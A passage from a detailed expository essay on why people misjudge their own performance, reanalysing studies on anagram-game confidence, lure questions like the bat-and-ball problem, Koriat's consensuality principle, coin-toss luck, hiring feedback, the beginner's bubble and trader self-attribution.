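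The coefficients also do not suggest equally weak reactions. For two players who both start with 60% confidence in passing the middle level, the first regression predicts that one who solves nearly everything in rounds one to four will still report about 60%, while one who solves three or fewer each time, with results getting worse, will report about 28%. Perhaps the first player expected to do well on easy anagrams and learned little, but the second player's fall of more than 30 points is not a weak reaction to bad news.

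### Does the model fit the players?

The table of three weights cannot test the model, because each row fits one average with one free parameter. If a group expects to fail, some value of *μ* will reproduce any confidence above the group's true chance of success.

As a check, Lévy-Garboua and colleagues applied the 33% weight from the low third to the other two thirds. With that weight, the confidence of the medium and high thirds about the high level would make sense if 12% and 25% of them, respectively, passed it. The actual pass rates were 10% and 27%.

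The formula fits the middle level less well. According to the paper, 190 of the 357 players who passed training should have stopped there. Together with the 53 who failed training, they make up 59% of all players. With the 43% weight and the actual pass rate of 21%, the formula gives an average confidence of 0.57 × 21 + 0.43 × 59, or about 37%, but players in the two assigned groups reported about 52%. Even if everyone who did not pass the middle level had expected to fail it, the formula would give only 46%.

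The formula underestimates the confidence of the stronger players. Those who were right to go on passed the middle level a little under half the time, so by the formula they should have imagined failing and reported about 27%, the lowest chance at which going on could ever be worthwhile. Many of them should therefore have reported chances too low to justify going on, but 158 of the 167 able players reported chances that justified it. A different weight would not help much, because doubt can only lower the confidence of people who expect to succeed, and players who went on reported between 55% and 60% on average in every third. Their overconfidence has to come from starting estimates that were already too high, which the model does not explain.

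The formulas also imply that the chance players report drops suddenly at the dividing line. If the line were at 40%, a player with a 39% chance would report 65% and one with a 41% chance would report 23%. Differences between people would blur the drop in an average, but Lévy-Garboua and colleagues do not look for it.

A 43% weight on one imagined observation means the player's total evidence after round four, including the imagined outcome, is worth 1 / 0.43, or about 2.3 observations. In the regression, the four rounds just played account for 14% of that total, or about a third of an observation. By the same reasoning, all nine rounds are worth about one observation. So a single imagined success would count as much as passing the whole training level, which could take over an hour. That seems implausible, though the 43% comes from the weakest third and may not apply to everyone.

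The researchers also did not observe the imagined outcomes, because they did not ask players what they had pictured before answering. They could have asked a random half of the players to describe how things might turn out the opposite way. If people already do this without prompting, the request should change their answers very little.

### Noise and first impressions

Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, explained similar patterns by random error alone. Suppose some events have a 95% chance and others 75%. People know these chances, but their answers are 10 points too high or too low, equally often, and cannot exceed 100%. For events with a 95% chance, people answer 85% or 100%, which average 92.5%, so they look underconfident. But all the events they rate at 100% have a 95% chance, so they also look overconfident. Erev and colleagues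 reanalysed three studies and found both results in the same data, depending on whether they grouped answers by the true probability or the stated one.

Lévy-Garboua and colleagues object that this theory is only qualitative and cannot account for confidence in the middle of the scale. The objection is no longer a good one, because Magnus and Peresetsky have built a model, based on the limits of a grading scale, that gives an exact prediction for every grade.

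A bigger problem is that the errors would have to be very large. If errors follow a bell curve and answers beyond the scale end up at its limits, people with a 98% chance of success will average 79% only if their errors have a standard deviation of about 50 points, roughly four times what Magnus and Peresetsky measured among exam-takers. About half of these people would then answer 100%, but only 14% of the anagram players did so for the training level before the game. For people with a 1% chance to average 34%, the standard deviation would have to exceed 100 points. Noise on a bounded scale probably contributes to the pattern but cannot produce most of it.

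Ordinary shrinkage towards a prior does better than the doubt model. The players' first impressions averaged 60% for the middle level and about 43% for the high level. If the low third started from these averages and gave them 73% and 79% of the weight, respectively, they would arrive at 45% and 34%, the figures that the doubt model was meant to explain. Shrinkage has as many free parameters as the doubt model, but it does not require imagined successes, and its weights are close to those in the regressions.

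It is unclear why the first impressions were so optimistic. The game was unfamiliar and may have been harder than it looked. Since everyone played the same game, everyone would then have erred in the same direction, as Moore and Healy's participants did before their hard quizzes. Running the anagram game at several levels of difficulty would show whether first impressions are too high in general or just insensitive to difficulty.

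Experiments on other kinds of judgment give the doubt model little support. Chan, Charness and colleagues (2024), in *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating*, showed 118 students grids of 100 black and white squares and asked for the chance that a randomly chosen square was white. In one condition the students saw each grid for only a quarter of a second, so they had reason to doubt their estimates. If doubt acts as a contrarian signal, they should have guessed too low for mostly white grids and too high for mostly black ones. Their average guesses were 86% when the true figure was 90% and 22% when it was 20%, which fits the prediction, but 74% when it was 70%, which does not. Without the answers more than 20 points off, the averages for 90% and 20% became 91% and 16%. The small shifts towards the middle therefore came from a few large errors, as Erev and colleagues' account would predict.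 However, the students were judging a picture, and they were paid only for answers within 3 points of the truth, which rewards a single best guess and may hide doubt.

Uninformative clues can pull beliefs towards the middle. In *Fooling Yourself* (Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues, 2026), participants estimated how likely each of two suspects was to be behind a series of thefts. Some clues were equally likely whoever was guilty. Participants changed their estimates after 76% of these clues, by 14 percentage points on average, and often moved to exactly 50% even when they had leaned strongly towards one suspect. When the experimenters replaced these clues with a message that there was no new information, the average change was only 5 points and the resets to 50% almost disappeared. Such resets would make people underconfident about likely successes and overconfident about unlikely ones. Unlike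 the contrarian signal, they require an outside prompt and end at 50% whatever the earlier belief.

### Imagined success and misread success

Lévy-Garboua and colleagues use "illusory signal" for both the contrarian signal and the confidence that players gained by passing training late. In a summary for the Paris School of Economics, *Why are we sometimes over-confident about our chances of success*, they attribute the overconfidence to the first, easy successes. But a late pass is a real event. Players who passed late were less likely to pass the next level, so a player who takes a late pass as good news has misread it, a mistake that requires no doubt or imagination.

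"Illusory signals of success" argues that doubt can also explain the late-pass effect. A player who planned to go on after round four might make slow progress, decide privately that continuing was no longer worthwhile, and then imagine succeeding. With the weights above, that would add about 33 points to the player's confidence. Players who passed three rounds later were only about 7 points more confident, so the share who changed their minds in this way would have to be at least 20 percentage points higher among late passers than among early ones. Nobody has checked whether it was.

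The two explanations differ most clearly for players who had given up hope after round four and then passed. If they misread their pass as good news, their confidence should rise sharply. If doubt is what makes players imagine success, those who now think it worthwhile to continue should start imagining failure, which should hold their confidence down. Telling players how earlier players who passed late had fared would also help to separate the explanations, because it should correct a misreading, but someone who expects to fail could still imagine success.

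## Wrong answers that feel right

In the anagram game, the screen confirmed each correct answer, so players always knew how many they had solved. On most tests, people learn their results later, if at all, and until then have to judge each answer by how it feels. Many wrong answers feel right, because people who always apply the same wrong rule may never have a reason to hesitate, and some questions bring a wrong answer to mind before the right one. When most people make the same mistake, they can even be more confident than the few who answer correctly.

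### Applying a wrong rule every time

Suppose Joan and Peter are adding 1/2 and 1/3. Peter converts both fractions to sixths and gets 5/6. Joan adds the tops and then the bottoms and gets 2/5. She does this with every pair of fractions, so the work goes smoothly, and whenever she rechecks an answer she gets the same one.

Getting the same answer twice is fairly good evidence that a person is not guessing. Joan and Peter always repeat their answers, while someone guessing between two answers would do so half the time, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2. But Joan's wrong rule produces the same answer each time, just as Peter's right one does, so repetition is no evidence that a rule is right (the likelihood ratio is 1). Joan could find her mistake by noticing that 2/5 is smaller than 1/2, but she has no reason to compare them.

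Williams, Dunning and Kruger (2013) argued in *The hobgoblin of consistency* that people become more confident the more consistently they approach a set of problems, whether or not their answers are right. *From a Measure of Confidence to a Measure of the Level of Knowledge* similarly reports that people who answer the same question several times are most confident in the answer they give most often. This also happens with questions about social attitudes, so consistency can raise confidence even when there is no right answer.

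Kruger and Dunning's card problems can lead people to make the same mistake repeatedly. In a typical problem, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule, so testing it requires turning over A and 7. Many people choose A and 4, the vowel and the even number mentioned in the rule. Someone who does this on all ten problems will get them all wrong without ever feeling stuck.

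On average, Kruger and Dunning's weakest students thought they had solved 5.5 of these problems, but that average does not separate students who always used one wrong rule from students who guessed. It would be the same if half the students always used one wrong rule and thought they had solved nine, while the other half guessed and thought they had solved two.

### The bat and the ball

Some questions have a lure, a wrong answer that comes to mind at once. The best known is from the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short problems that Shane Frederick published in 2005. Someone pays $1.10 in total for a bat and a ball. The bat is $1.00 dearer than the ball, and the task is to work out the ball's price.

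Most people think of 10 cents. But then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. If the ball costs *x* dollars, the bat costs *x* + 1, so

*x* + (*x* + 1) = 1.10

which gives 2*x* = 0.10 and a price of 5 cents.

People who answer 10 cents seem to have subtracted $1.00 from $1.10. Their subtraction is correct, and it would have been the right method if the bat had cost exactly $1.00. In an experiment described in PsyPost's *We know when we're being lazy thinkers*, 98% of people solved a version like that, and 21% solved the original. Because the same quick subtraction gives the right answer to one problem and the wrong answer to the other, people can't tell from its ease which problem they have.

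Coutinho, Thomas and colleagues (2021), in *Dunning-Kruger Effect*, gave seven problems with tempting wrong answers to 169 female students in Abu Dhabi. The students had to work out, for example, what place a runner is in after passing the person in second place (second, though many people say first), and how many students are in a class if Jerry has both the 15th highest and the 15th lowest mark (29, though many say 30). Afterwards they estimated how many problems they had got right.

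| Quarter | Students | Right answers | Lure answers | Right and lure answers together | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 70 | 0.56 | 4.21 | 4.77 | 4.81 |
| Second | 50 | 2.00 | 2.82 | 4.82 | 4.94 |
| Third | 37 | 3.00 | 2.35 | 5.35 | 4.68 |
| Highest | 12 | 4.25 | 1.67 | 5.92 | 5.25 |

(Coutinho and colleagues describe the lure figures as differences between two kinds of error, but they match the study's overall average of 3.21 lure answers per student.)

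The lowest-scoring quarter of students overestimated their score by 4.26 questions out of seven. All four quarters expected about five right answers, and the third quarter expected slightly fewer than the lowest. Based on these averages, estimates rose by only about 0.04 of a question for each extra right answer. The test was noisy, with an internal consistency of 0.36 (1 is perfect), and noise flattens the measured slope. Correcting for it raises the slope to about 0.1, although with so few students it could be as high as 0.5.

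In the two lower quarters, students' estimates almost exactly matched the number of right and lure answers combined, as if they had counted both as correct. Individual students did not follow this pattern closely. Within the lowest quarter, the combined count explained only about 6% of the variation in estimates, though it predicted them better than the number of right answers alone.

Coutinho and colleagues also used regressions to compare lure answers with other mistakes. In the whole sample, each lure answer went with 0.999 questions more overestimation, and each other mistake with 0.837. They conclude that lures are a major cause of overestimation, but most of both figures is arithmetic. Every question is either right, a lure answer or another mistake, so

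overestimation = expected score − 7 + lure answers + other mistakes

If students' expectations had nothing to do with their mistakes, both figures would be 1, so the amount by which each falls below 1 shows how much that kind of mistake lowered the score students expected. Giving a lure answer instead of a right one lowered it by 0.001 of a question, and making another kind of mistake lowered it by 0.16. Students therefore had a slight sense of their ordinary mistakes and practically none of their lure answers. The difference between the two figures is only just statistically significant.

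In the lowest quarter, each lure answer lowered students' expected score by about 0.09, and each other mistake lowered it by 0.34. Coutinho and colleagues found no significant relationship between either kind of mistake and overestimation in the highest quarter, but with only 12 students in that group, they were unlikely to detect one.

Coutinho and colleagues suggest that weak students take the ease of an answer as a sign that it is right. They cite an experiment by Thompson and colleagues in which people gave the first answer that came to mind and rated how right it felt. Faster answers felt more right, although all the intuitive answers were wrong. Coutinho and colleagues did not time their own students, so they could not check whether the tempting wrong answers came faster.

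The students rated their trust in their intuition on a five-point scale. Those who trusted it more did no better or worse on the test and gave no more lure answers, but they expected to score about half a question higher for each point on the scale. Some of the students' confidence therefore came from their general trust in their intuition.

Estimates are not always this flat across ability groups. Coutinho and colleagues report that Pennycook and colleagues (2017) used eight similar problems, on which the weakest group got 1.42 right but expected 4.78. The strongest group slightly underestimated its score, so it must have expected a good deal more than 4.78.

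### What people know when they see past the lure

*The Metacognitive Advantage of Deliberative Thinkers* (Mata, Ferreira and Sherman, 2013) reports that people who answer 5 cents have usually thought of 10 cents first. This gives them two reasons for confidence that people who stop at 10 cents, thinking the question is easy, don't have. They have compared two answers and found one wrong, and they know that the problem is a trap, so they can guess that many others fell into it.

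Mata and colleagues gave Frederick's three problems to 86 students in Indiana and asked them about their own scores and other people's. In a second study, 75 students in Lisbon rated their confidence from 1 to 9 after each answer.

| Problems solved | Expected own score (of 3) | Expected percentile | Share of others they thought had solved all three | Confidence per answer (second study) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
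| 0 | 2.3 | 68 | 75% | 7.3 |
| 1 | 2.1 | 67 | 46% | 7.4 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 72 | 47% | 8.0 |
| 3 | 2.9 | 88 | 38% | 8.7 |

Only 19% had solved all three. Students who fell for every lure placed themselves at the 68th percentile but also said they had done about as well as everyone else. Nearly all these students thought most people had given the same answers. Most students who solved all three guessed correctly that others had given the lure answers.

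The students who solved all three problems judged their rank unusually well, placing themselves within 3 percentile points of their actual position on average, whereas Kruger and Dunning's best students underrated themselves by 11 to 19 points on three of their four tests. Strong students can't tell which questions on an ordinary grammar test other people find hard, but they get a clue when a question contains a lure.

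A third study tested this by removing the trap from half the problems. Forty-six students judged which of two groups a person belonged to, given the groups' proportions and a description of the person. The description pointed to the smaller group in the tricky problems and to the larger group in the straightforward ones, where the quick answer was also the right one. Students who relied on the proportions thought that 37% of others would solve all the tricky problems and 81% would solve all the straightforward ones. Those who relied on the description gave almost the same estimate for both, 60% and 64%. Only seven students relied on the proportions, but the difference is large.

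Confidence also differed within the same person. In the Lisbon study, students who fell for some lures but not others rated their confidence 8.3 on average when they were right and 7.1 when they were wrong. A cheerful temperament cannot explain this difference, because it would raise both figures.

Students who solved nothing were less confident than students who solved everything, and fewer of them would have bet money on their answers (64% against 100% in the second study). But willingness to bet was poor evidence of ability. The likelihood ratio was about 1.6, so if a student was equally likely to be from either group, learning that they would bet would raise the probability that they had solved everything from 50% to only 61%.

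### When most people make the same mistake

In 1975, the psychologist Asher Koriat asked people to match pairs of opposites in languages they did not know, such as *chou* and *mei*, with English pairs such as *beautiful* and *ugly*. They were right 58% of the time, a little better than chance, and they had some idea of when they were right. Answers they called wild guesses were right 54% of the time, and the answers they felt best about were right 66% of the time.

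Participants could hardly have known which translations were correct. Koriat suspected that certain answers appealed to most people, and that these usually happened to be right. The next year, he repeated the experiment with many pairs for which most people preferred the wrong translation. On those pairs, people were more confident when they were wrong. Their confidence reflected how popular the answer was, a pattern Koriat later called the consensuality principle.

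Koriat, in *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers* (2008), tested the same idea with general knowledge. In Haifa, 41 students answered 105 questions, some deliberately misleading, by choosing between two possible answers. They rated how sure they were of each answer, from 50% (a guess) to 100%. Koriat then separated the questions that at least 28 students got right from those that at least 28 got wrong.

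| | Most people right | No clear majority | Most people wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 35 | 57 | 13 |
| Answered correctly | 80.6% | 52.6% | 22.9% |
| Average confidence | 77.8% | 65.0% | 69.2% |
| Confidence in right answers | 80.3% | 65.3% | 65.5% |
| Confidence in wrong answers | 66.5% | 64.0% | 70.3% |

(The paper prints the first two percentages in the "most people right" column the other way round, but only this order fits its other averages.)

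On the 13 misleading questions, students were about 5 points more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones, and 29 of the 39 students whose answers allowed the comparison showed this pattern. Students who picked out their best answers to these questions by confidence would generally have done worse than by choosing at random.

Koriat's explanation is that people with similar backgrounds draw on similar memories. Suppose Clare has to say whether Sydney or Canberra is the capital of Australia and doesn't know. She may remember that Sydney is larger, or that she has seen its opera house on television. Of all the things that might come to her mind, 70% favour Sydney. If she thinks of five at random, chooses the city that most of them favour, and takes the share that agree as her confidence, then:

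- 84% of the time she will say Sydney, with an average confidence of 77%;
- 16% of the time she will say Canberra, with an average confidence of 64%.

Most people like Clare will therefore choose the wrong city, and they will be more confident than those who choose the right one. If the question were which city is larger, the same memories would lead most of them confidently to the right answer.

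Speed had the same effect. Students chose the popular answer faster than the unpopular one, even when it was wrong, and they were more confident in quick answers on all three kinds of question. Trusting quick answers is sensible in everyday life, where the first answer to come to mind is usually right. It fails on misleading questions because people cannot tell which questions are misleading.

The principle seems to apply to both strong and weak students. Koriat split his students into a weaker half, who got 53% of the questions right, and a stronger half, who got 63%, and the pattern in the table was the same in both halves. Average confidence was 67.6% in the weaker half and 71.9% in the stronger half. The stronger half were about 11 points more accurate but only 4 points more confident.

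Some questions draw on shared memories more than others. *Inter-Item Differences in Metacognitive Judgments* (Koriat and Yehudai, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 36 people said whether they would recognise the answers to general-knowledge questions. The correlation between the strength of a person's feeling and the share of other people who felt the same way averaged 0.22, but ranged from −0.41 to 0.90 across questions. When Koriat and Yehudai split the people into two groups, the same questions tended to have high correlations in both, so the variation was not just noise. The correlation was strongest for questions that brought a lot of information to mind, correct or not. A question on which people have no shared impressions is less likely to make them all confidently wrong.

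People who solved the bat-and-ball problem were surer than those who didn't, the opposite of what Koriat found with misleading questions. One likely reason is that the right answer to the bat-and-ball problem is easy to check. Someone who thinks of 5 cents can check that $0.05 and $1.05 add up to the total, but someone who suspects that Canberra is the capital of Australia may have no way to confirm it. Mata (2023), in *Overconfidence in the Cognitive Reflection Test*, similarly suggests that thinking of a rival answer raises confidence when people can verify which answer is right and lowers it when they can't, but he leaves this to future experiments.

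### Half-noticed mistakes

People who fall for a lure often have some doubt about their answer. In *Bats, balls, and substitution sensitivity* (2013), people who gave the wrong answer to the bat-and-ball problem were less sure of it than of their answer to a version without a lure. In *Biased but in Doubt* (2011), De Neys, Cromheeke and Osman found a similar drop in confidence on other reasoning problems when people gave an intuitive answer that conflicted with the correct one. They concluded that people realise these answers are not fully justified.

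Mata thinks this conclusion goes too far. The drop in confidence could mean that people notice something odd about the question without realising that their answer is wrong. He also asks why people who sense a mistake would report lower confidence but not low confidence. In some earlier studies, people were 85% or even 91.5% sure of their wrong answers.

Earlier studies had compared lure problems with easy ones that almost nobody gets wrong, so they could not show how confident people are when they make an ordinary mistake. Mata filled this gap in four studies with 389 people in total. The first two compared Frederick's problems with general-knowledge questions. The third compared them with similar sums that have no obvious quick answer, such as working out the price of a piece of fruit when it costs $8.47 together with a $6.71 cake. The fourth used 20 problems, half with lures and half changed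 slightly so that the quick answer was correct. People rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 9:

| Study | Lure problems: right | Lure problems: wrong | Other problems: right | Other problems: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.5 | 6.8 | 7.1 | 4.4 |
| 2 | 8.0 | 6.6 | 6.7 | 4.1 |
| 3 | 8.1 | 6.3 | 7.3 | 5.4 |
| 4 | 6.9 | 6.3 | 7.1 | 4.2 |

In the first two studies, people were about as sure of their wrong answers to lure problems as of their right answers to general-knowledge questions. In the third and fourth, they were about a point less sure of their wrong answers to lure problems than of their right answers to the other problems. In all four, they were less sure of their wrong answers to lure problems than of their right ones. Both sides are therefore partly right, because people have some error sensitivity on lure problems, but less than on other problems, where their confidence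 falls much further when they are wrong.

Jansen and colleagues' model assumes that people misjudge right and wrong answers equally often, but on lure problems they mostly mistake wrong answers for right ones.

Error sensitivity also varied from person to person. In the fourth study, Mata estimated how well each person could override a quick answer by subtracting the share of lure problems they got wrong from the share of other problems they got right. People with higher scores were better at telling their right answers to lure problems from their wrong ones, though the correlation was only 0.22. This gives some support to Kruger and Dunning's explanation that solving a problem and judging the solution take the same skill.

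### Why doubt may not lower the total

If people are less sure of lure answers than of right ones, the weakest students in Coutinho and colleagues' study should have expected lower scores than the others. They didn't, perhaps because people estimate their score by counting the answers they think are right. Suppose Joan falls for all seven lures and is 75% sure of each answer, while Peter gets all seven right and is 95% sure of each. If they added up these probabilities, Joan would expect 5.25 right answers and Peter 6.65. But if they counted the answers they thought were right, both would say seven. Joan's doubts would lower her total only if they made her think an answer was probably wrong.

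Students in the two lower quarters in Abu Dhabi seem to have counted this way. The two upper quarters expected about 0.7 fewer right answers than their combined count of right and lure answers, so they may have discounted some of their lure answers. Nobody asked the students how they reached their estimates, and they rated only their total score. Asking people to rate each answer as they give it and estimate their total at the end would show whether doubts about single answers disappear when people estimate the total.

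Equal confidence is therefore more plausible when people estimate their total score than when they judge a single answer, and only among people who fall for at least some of the lures. In Abu Dhabi, the three lowest-scoring quarters expected nearly the same score, although they averaged between 0.6 and 3 correct answers and nobody in them solved more than three questions. In Indiana, students who solved none of the three problems expected to solve 2.3 and those who solved one expected 2.1, but those who solved all three expected 2.9.

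People's doubts may be easy to strengthen. Mata cites an experiment in which people saw the correct answer presented as one possible response but were not told it was correct. Those who had fallen for the lure became much less sure of their own answer. In other studies, people grew less confident when they only had to think of different answers someone else might give.

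## Early luck and one-sided feedback

People can also misjudge their ability when they see results. A few lucky results at the start can look like skill, and people often learn the outcomes of only some of their decisions. Someone who hires staff, for example, rarely learns how the rejected applicants would have done.

### Winning coin tosses early

In 1975, the psychologists Ellen Langer and Jane Roth asked students to predict 30 coin tosses. An experimenter tossed the coin in front of them, and they called heads or tails while it was in the air. Langer and Roth had fixed the results in advance, so every student won exactly 15 times, but in one of three orders:

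| Order | Wins in the first 8 tosses | Wins in the first 15 | Wins in the last 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early wins | 7 | 10 | 5 |
| Late wins | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Mixed | 4 | 7 | 8 |

The students who won early rated themselves better at predicting coin tosses than the other two groups did. They also remembered winning more often and expected to win more of the next 100 tosses.

Nobody can predict a fair coin, so a correct guess has a likelihood ratio of 1. Even on a task that takes skill, the order of the wins would not affect the Bayesian benchmark if ability stayed constant, because the product of 30 likelihood ratios is the same in any order. The early winners seem to have formed an opinion of themselves in the first few tosses and then given too little weight to their later losses.

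Eben, Chen and colleagues (*Outcome sequences and illusion of control*, 2022) repeated the experiment online with 289 people, using an animated coin and the same three orders. Everyone earned the same £1 bonus. The table compares the early winners with the late winners.

| Question | How much higher the early winners' answers were | Chance of a gap this large if order had no effect |
|---|---|---|
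| How good are you at predicting outcomes like these? (0–100) | 6.0 | 4.2% |
| How well would you do if distracted? (0–100) | 8.1 | 1.1% |
| How much would you improve with practice? (0–100) | −0.3 | 95% |
| How many of the 30 did you get right? | 1.5 | 0.7% |
| How many of the next 100 would you get right? | 5.7 | 1.1% |

Eben and colleagues had decided to count a gap as significant only if the chance in the last column was below 1%, because they were testing five questions at once. Only the question about past wins passed. A combined score for all five questions also passed, but they decided to combine them after seeing the data. They write that the effect appeared on the same three questions as in 1975, but only two match, because Langer and Roth had found a gap in self-rated ability and none on the question about distraction.

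The gaps were between 0.3 and 0.4 standard deviations on four of the questions, less than half the average of 0.89 in four earlier studies. *Heads I win, tails it's chance*, an entry in FORRT's register of replications, lists this experiment as a successful replication and a follow-up by the same team as a mixed result.

The early winners may have forecast more wins because they misremembered their results, not because they had any special belief in their own skill. They recalled 1.5 more wins out of 30 than the late winners, or 5 more per 100, and expected 5.7 more in the next 100. Projecting the record they remembered would have produced nearly the same difference. Ejova, Navarro and Delfabbro (2013), in *Success-slope effects on the illusion of control and on remembered success-frequency*, raise a similar objection to Langer and Roth's questions, none of which asked directly how much control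 people thought they had.

Ejova and colleagues got the opposite result when they asked about control. Their 334 participants played a game modelled on a slot machine, in which a footballer took 48 free kicks and scored from eight of them. Participants chose the footballer, the direction of each kick and the bet, none of which affected whether he scored. Those whose goals came late credited their own skill the most. The order did not affect how many goals people remembered.

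One explanation is that late wins look like improvement, as they may have to the anagram players who passed training late. The questionnaire may also have raised late winners' scores, because it measured belief in skill partly with the statement "I got better with practice". Ejova and colleagues reviewed five earlier experiments, of which four found the strongest illusion after early wins and one after late wins.

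There is better evidence that luck changes confidence, whether it comes early or late. *People calibrate future expectations to past performance when predicting transparently random events* (Roberts, Hastie and Todorov, 2025) reports five experiments with more than 12,000 people, most of whom predicted tosses of a fair coin. The researchers did not rig the results, so about 30 people in every 1,000 got their first five tosses right by chance, and about 30 got them all wrong.

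For each extra correct guess, people expected to get 0.67 to 1.20 more of the next 20 tosses right, although the rational estimate was always 10. Lucky people also rated their ability to predict coin tosses higher and took bigger risks when they bet on the next tosses. Knowing more about probability helped only a little, since each correct guess still raised the estimate by 0.51 to 0.62 among the people who knew most.

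Part of this effect may come from people's beliefs about the coin. In one experiment, some participants made no predictions and earned money for heads. Each extra head they saw raised the number they expected in the next 20 tosses by 0.87. But when people who made predictions had been lucky, they also credited more of their results to skill, and in one experiment they were more confident that their advice on predicting coin tosses would help someone else.

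Everyone in the coin experiments had the same ability, so the results show that confidence can change when ability does not, but not how the confidence of weak and strong performers compares. Luck can also lower confidence, and Roberts and colleagues found that the excess pessimism of unlucky people was larger than the excess optimism of lucky people. Most people will become too confident only if something hides or discounts their failures.

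### Judges who see only the people they select

In 1978, the psychologists Einhorn and Hogarth tried to explain why people trust their own judgment when many studies had found it poor. Some studies had found no relationship between clinicians' predictions and what happened later. One reason for this confidence is that people who select others for a job or a course usually see results only for those they selected.

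Suppose Joan has to fill 20 jobs from 100 applicants, 60 of whom would do well. She cannot tell which ones, so she picks at random. On average, her decisions divide the applicants like this:

| | Would do well | Would do badly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Rejected | 48 | 32 | 80 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Joan's hit rate, the share of the people she hires who do well, is 60%. The rejected applicants would have done well just as often, which shows that her choices were no better than chance, but Joan sees only the first row. She has 12 successes to remember and never meets any of the 48 good applicants she turned away. (Luck will change the exact numbers, but about 80% of the time she will have between 10 and 14 successes.)

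Joan's hit rate can rise without any improvement in her judgment, for example if the base rate, the share of applicants who would do well, is higher. If 80 of the 100 applicants were suitable, she would average 16 successes out of 20 while still picking at random.

Joan's hit rate also rises if the people she hires get help. Suppose that only 60 applicants are suitable, but training prevents half of the failures among new staff. Four of the eight hires who would have failed now succeed, and her hit rate is again 80%. With 80 suitable applicants and the training, it would be 90%. The rejected applicants get no training, so even if Joan heard how they did elsewhere, their results would seem to confirm that she had chosen well.

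The share of applicants selected makes no difference to someone who picks at random, but it matters for anyone with a little skill. Suppose Peter rates all 100 applicants and hires those he rates highest, and his ratings have a correlation of 0.3 with how well people would do. If both follow a bell curve and 60 applicants are suitable, his hit rate depends on how many he hires:

| Share of applicants hired | Peter's hit rate |
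|---|---|
| 80% | 64% |
| 50% | 69% |
| 20% | 76% |
| 5% | 82% |

Peter's skill is the same in every row, but he will look like a better judge in a year with few vacancies because he hires only the applicants he feels surest about.

Hit rates can therefore rank judges in the wrong order. If Peter's ratings had a correlation of 0.5 with results, he would be a much better judge than before. If he chose the top 20% of a field where only half the applicants are suitable, his hit rate would be 78%. Joan would have a higher hit rate on average by picking at random from a field where 80% are suitable.

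Suppose Joan works in that easier field and gets 16 successes out of 20. She starts with even odds that she is a good judge, and assumes a good judge would be right 75% of the time and a hopeless one 50%. Each success then multiplies her odds by 1.5, and each failure halves them. Her odds become 1.5¹⁶ × 0.5⁴, or about 41 to 1, so she is 98% sure that she is a good judge.

In fact, a judge with no skill would be right 80% of the time in this field, and one whose ratings correlated 0.3 with results would be right about 90% of the time if they hired the top fifth. The correct odds that Joan is skilled are (0.9 / 0.8)¹⁶ × (0.1 / 0.2)⁴, or about 0.41 to 1, a probability of 29%. The record that convinced Joan of her skill was weak evidence against it. She could see this only if she knew how the people she rejected would have done, or at least how often applicants succeed in general.

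Other jobs provide even less feedback. Prims and Moore (2017), in *Overconfidence over the lifespan*, give the example of police officers, who with experience become more confident that they can tell when people are lying. An officer who follows a case to its end may wait years for a verdict, and the verdict may have little to do with whether the suspect lied when arrested.

The hiring example shows only that an unskilled judge can have a good record. Such judges may become as confident as skilled ones, depending on how they interpret that record. Testing this would require a study that measures both skill and confidence.

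### The beginner's bubble

Even someone who gets feedback on every decision can become too confident, especially after the first few. In *Overconfidence among beginners* (2018), Carmen Sanchez and David Dunning reported six studies of how confidence develops, four of which used learning tasks such as diagnosing invented "zombie diseases" from physical symptoms. According to Hot Air's *Skeptics say "do your own research." It's not that simple* (2022), a republished article that Dunning co-wrote, participants judged whether each imaginary patient was healthy or sick and learned after every case whether they were right. The symptoms were useful but imperfect guides, so even a good diagnostician should have remained somewhat unsure.

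Participants' confidence and accuracy followed different paths:

- At the start, participants were not overconfident.
- After a few cases, their confidence rose quickly, far ahead of their accuracy. Sanchez and Dunning call this the "beginner's bubble".
- Confidence then levelled off for a while, and accuracy kept improving slowly.
- Later, confidence began to rise again.

Sanchez and Dunning traced the bubble to theories, many of them wrong, that participants formed after only a few cases. A useless rule can easily look right in a small sample. Suppose Clare is considering five symptoms that have nothing to do with the disease, and each matches a patient's true condition half the time by chance. Any one symptom has a 1 in 8 chance of matching all of the first three cases, and there is a 49% chance that at least one of the five will. Clare may then believe she has found the rule. The chance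 that at least one would match ten cases in a row is only about 0.5%, so ten cases would almost certainly expose a useless rule.

This mechanism only requires Clare to try several theories, keep the one that fits and forget how many she tried, even if she never ignores bad news. Unlike the coin players, she is also learning something real, because some symptoms do help, so a rise in her confidence is partly justified.

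When confidence levels off while accuracy improves, the same person is equally confident at different levels of ability. A learner who says they are 70% sure could be early in that period and performing badly, or late in it and performing better. This compares one person at different times, so it does not show that, among people with the same amount of practice, weaker learners are as confident as stronger ones.

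*The psychology of being a beginner* (2022), a review of this research, distinguishes complete beginners, who know they are bad at a task, from people with a little experience, whose confidence surges. This fits Kruger and Dunning's expectation that people with no idea how to begin a task will not overestimate themselves.

The other two studies in *Overconfidence among beginners* looked for the same pattern in how people rate their financial knowledge. Self-ratings rose sharply among young adults, levelled off among older people and began to rise again in late adulthood. Actual knowledge rose more slowly and steadily throughout. These studies compared people of different ages, who also differ in schooling and in how they have had to manage money, so practice may explain only part of the pattern.

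Prims and Moore found little sign of a link between age and overestimation when people guessed strangers' weights from photographs. In their first study, of 183 people, age was also unrelated to performance, but older people were slightly surer of their estimates (the correlation between age and precision was 0.16). The lack of a clear link between age and overestimation does not contradict the beginner's bubble, because a surge followed by a plateau would not necessarily show up as a correlation, and few adults have practised guessing weights. The first study does suggest that getting older makes people surer of their judgments even when it doesn't make them more accurate.

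### Traders who take credit for their gains

Feedback can be complete and still have a one-sided effect if people give themselves too much credit for successes. Simon Gervais and Terrance Odean (2001) built this habit, called self-attribution bias, into a model of financial traders. A trader does not know at first whether they are good at interpreting information about a share, and learns from each gain or loss. They treat losses correctly but give gains too much weight:

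after a gain: new odds = old odds × *γ* × likelihood ratio of a gain

after a loss: new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio of a loss

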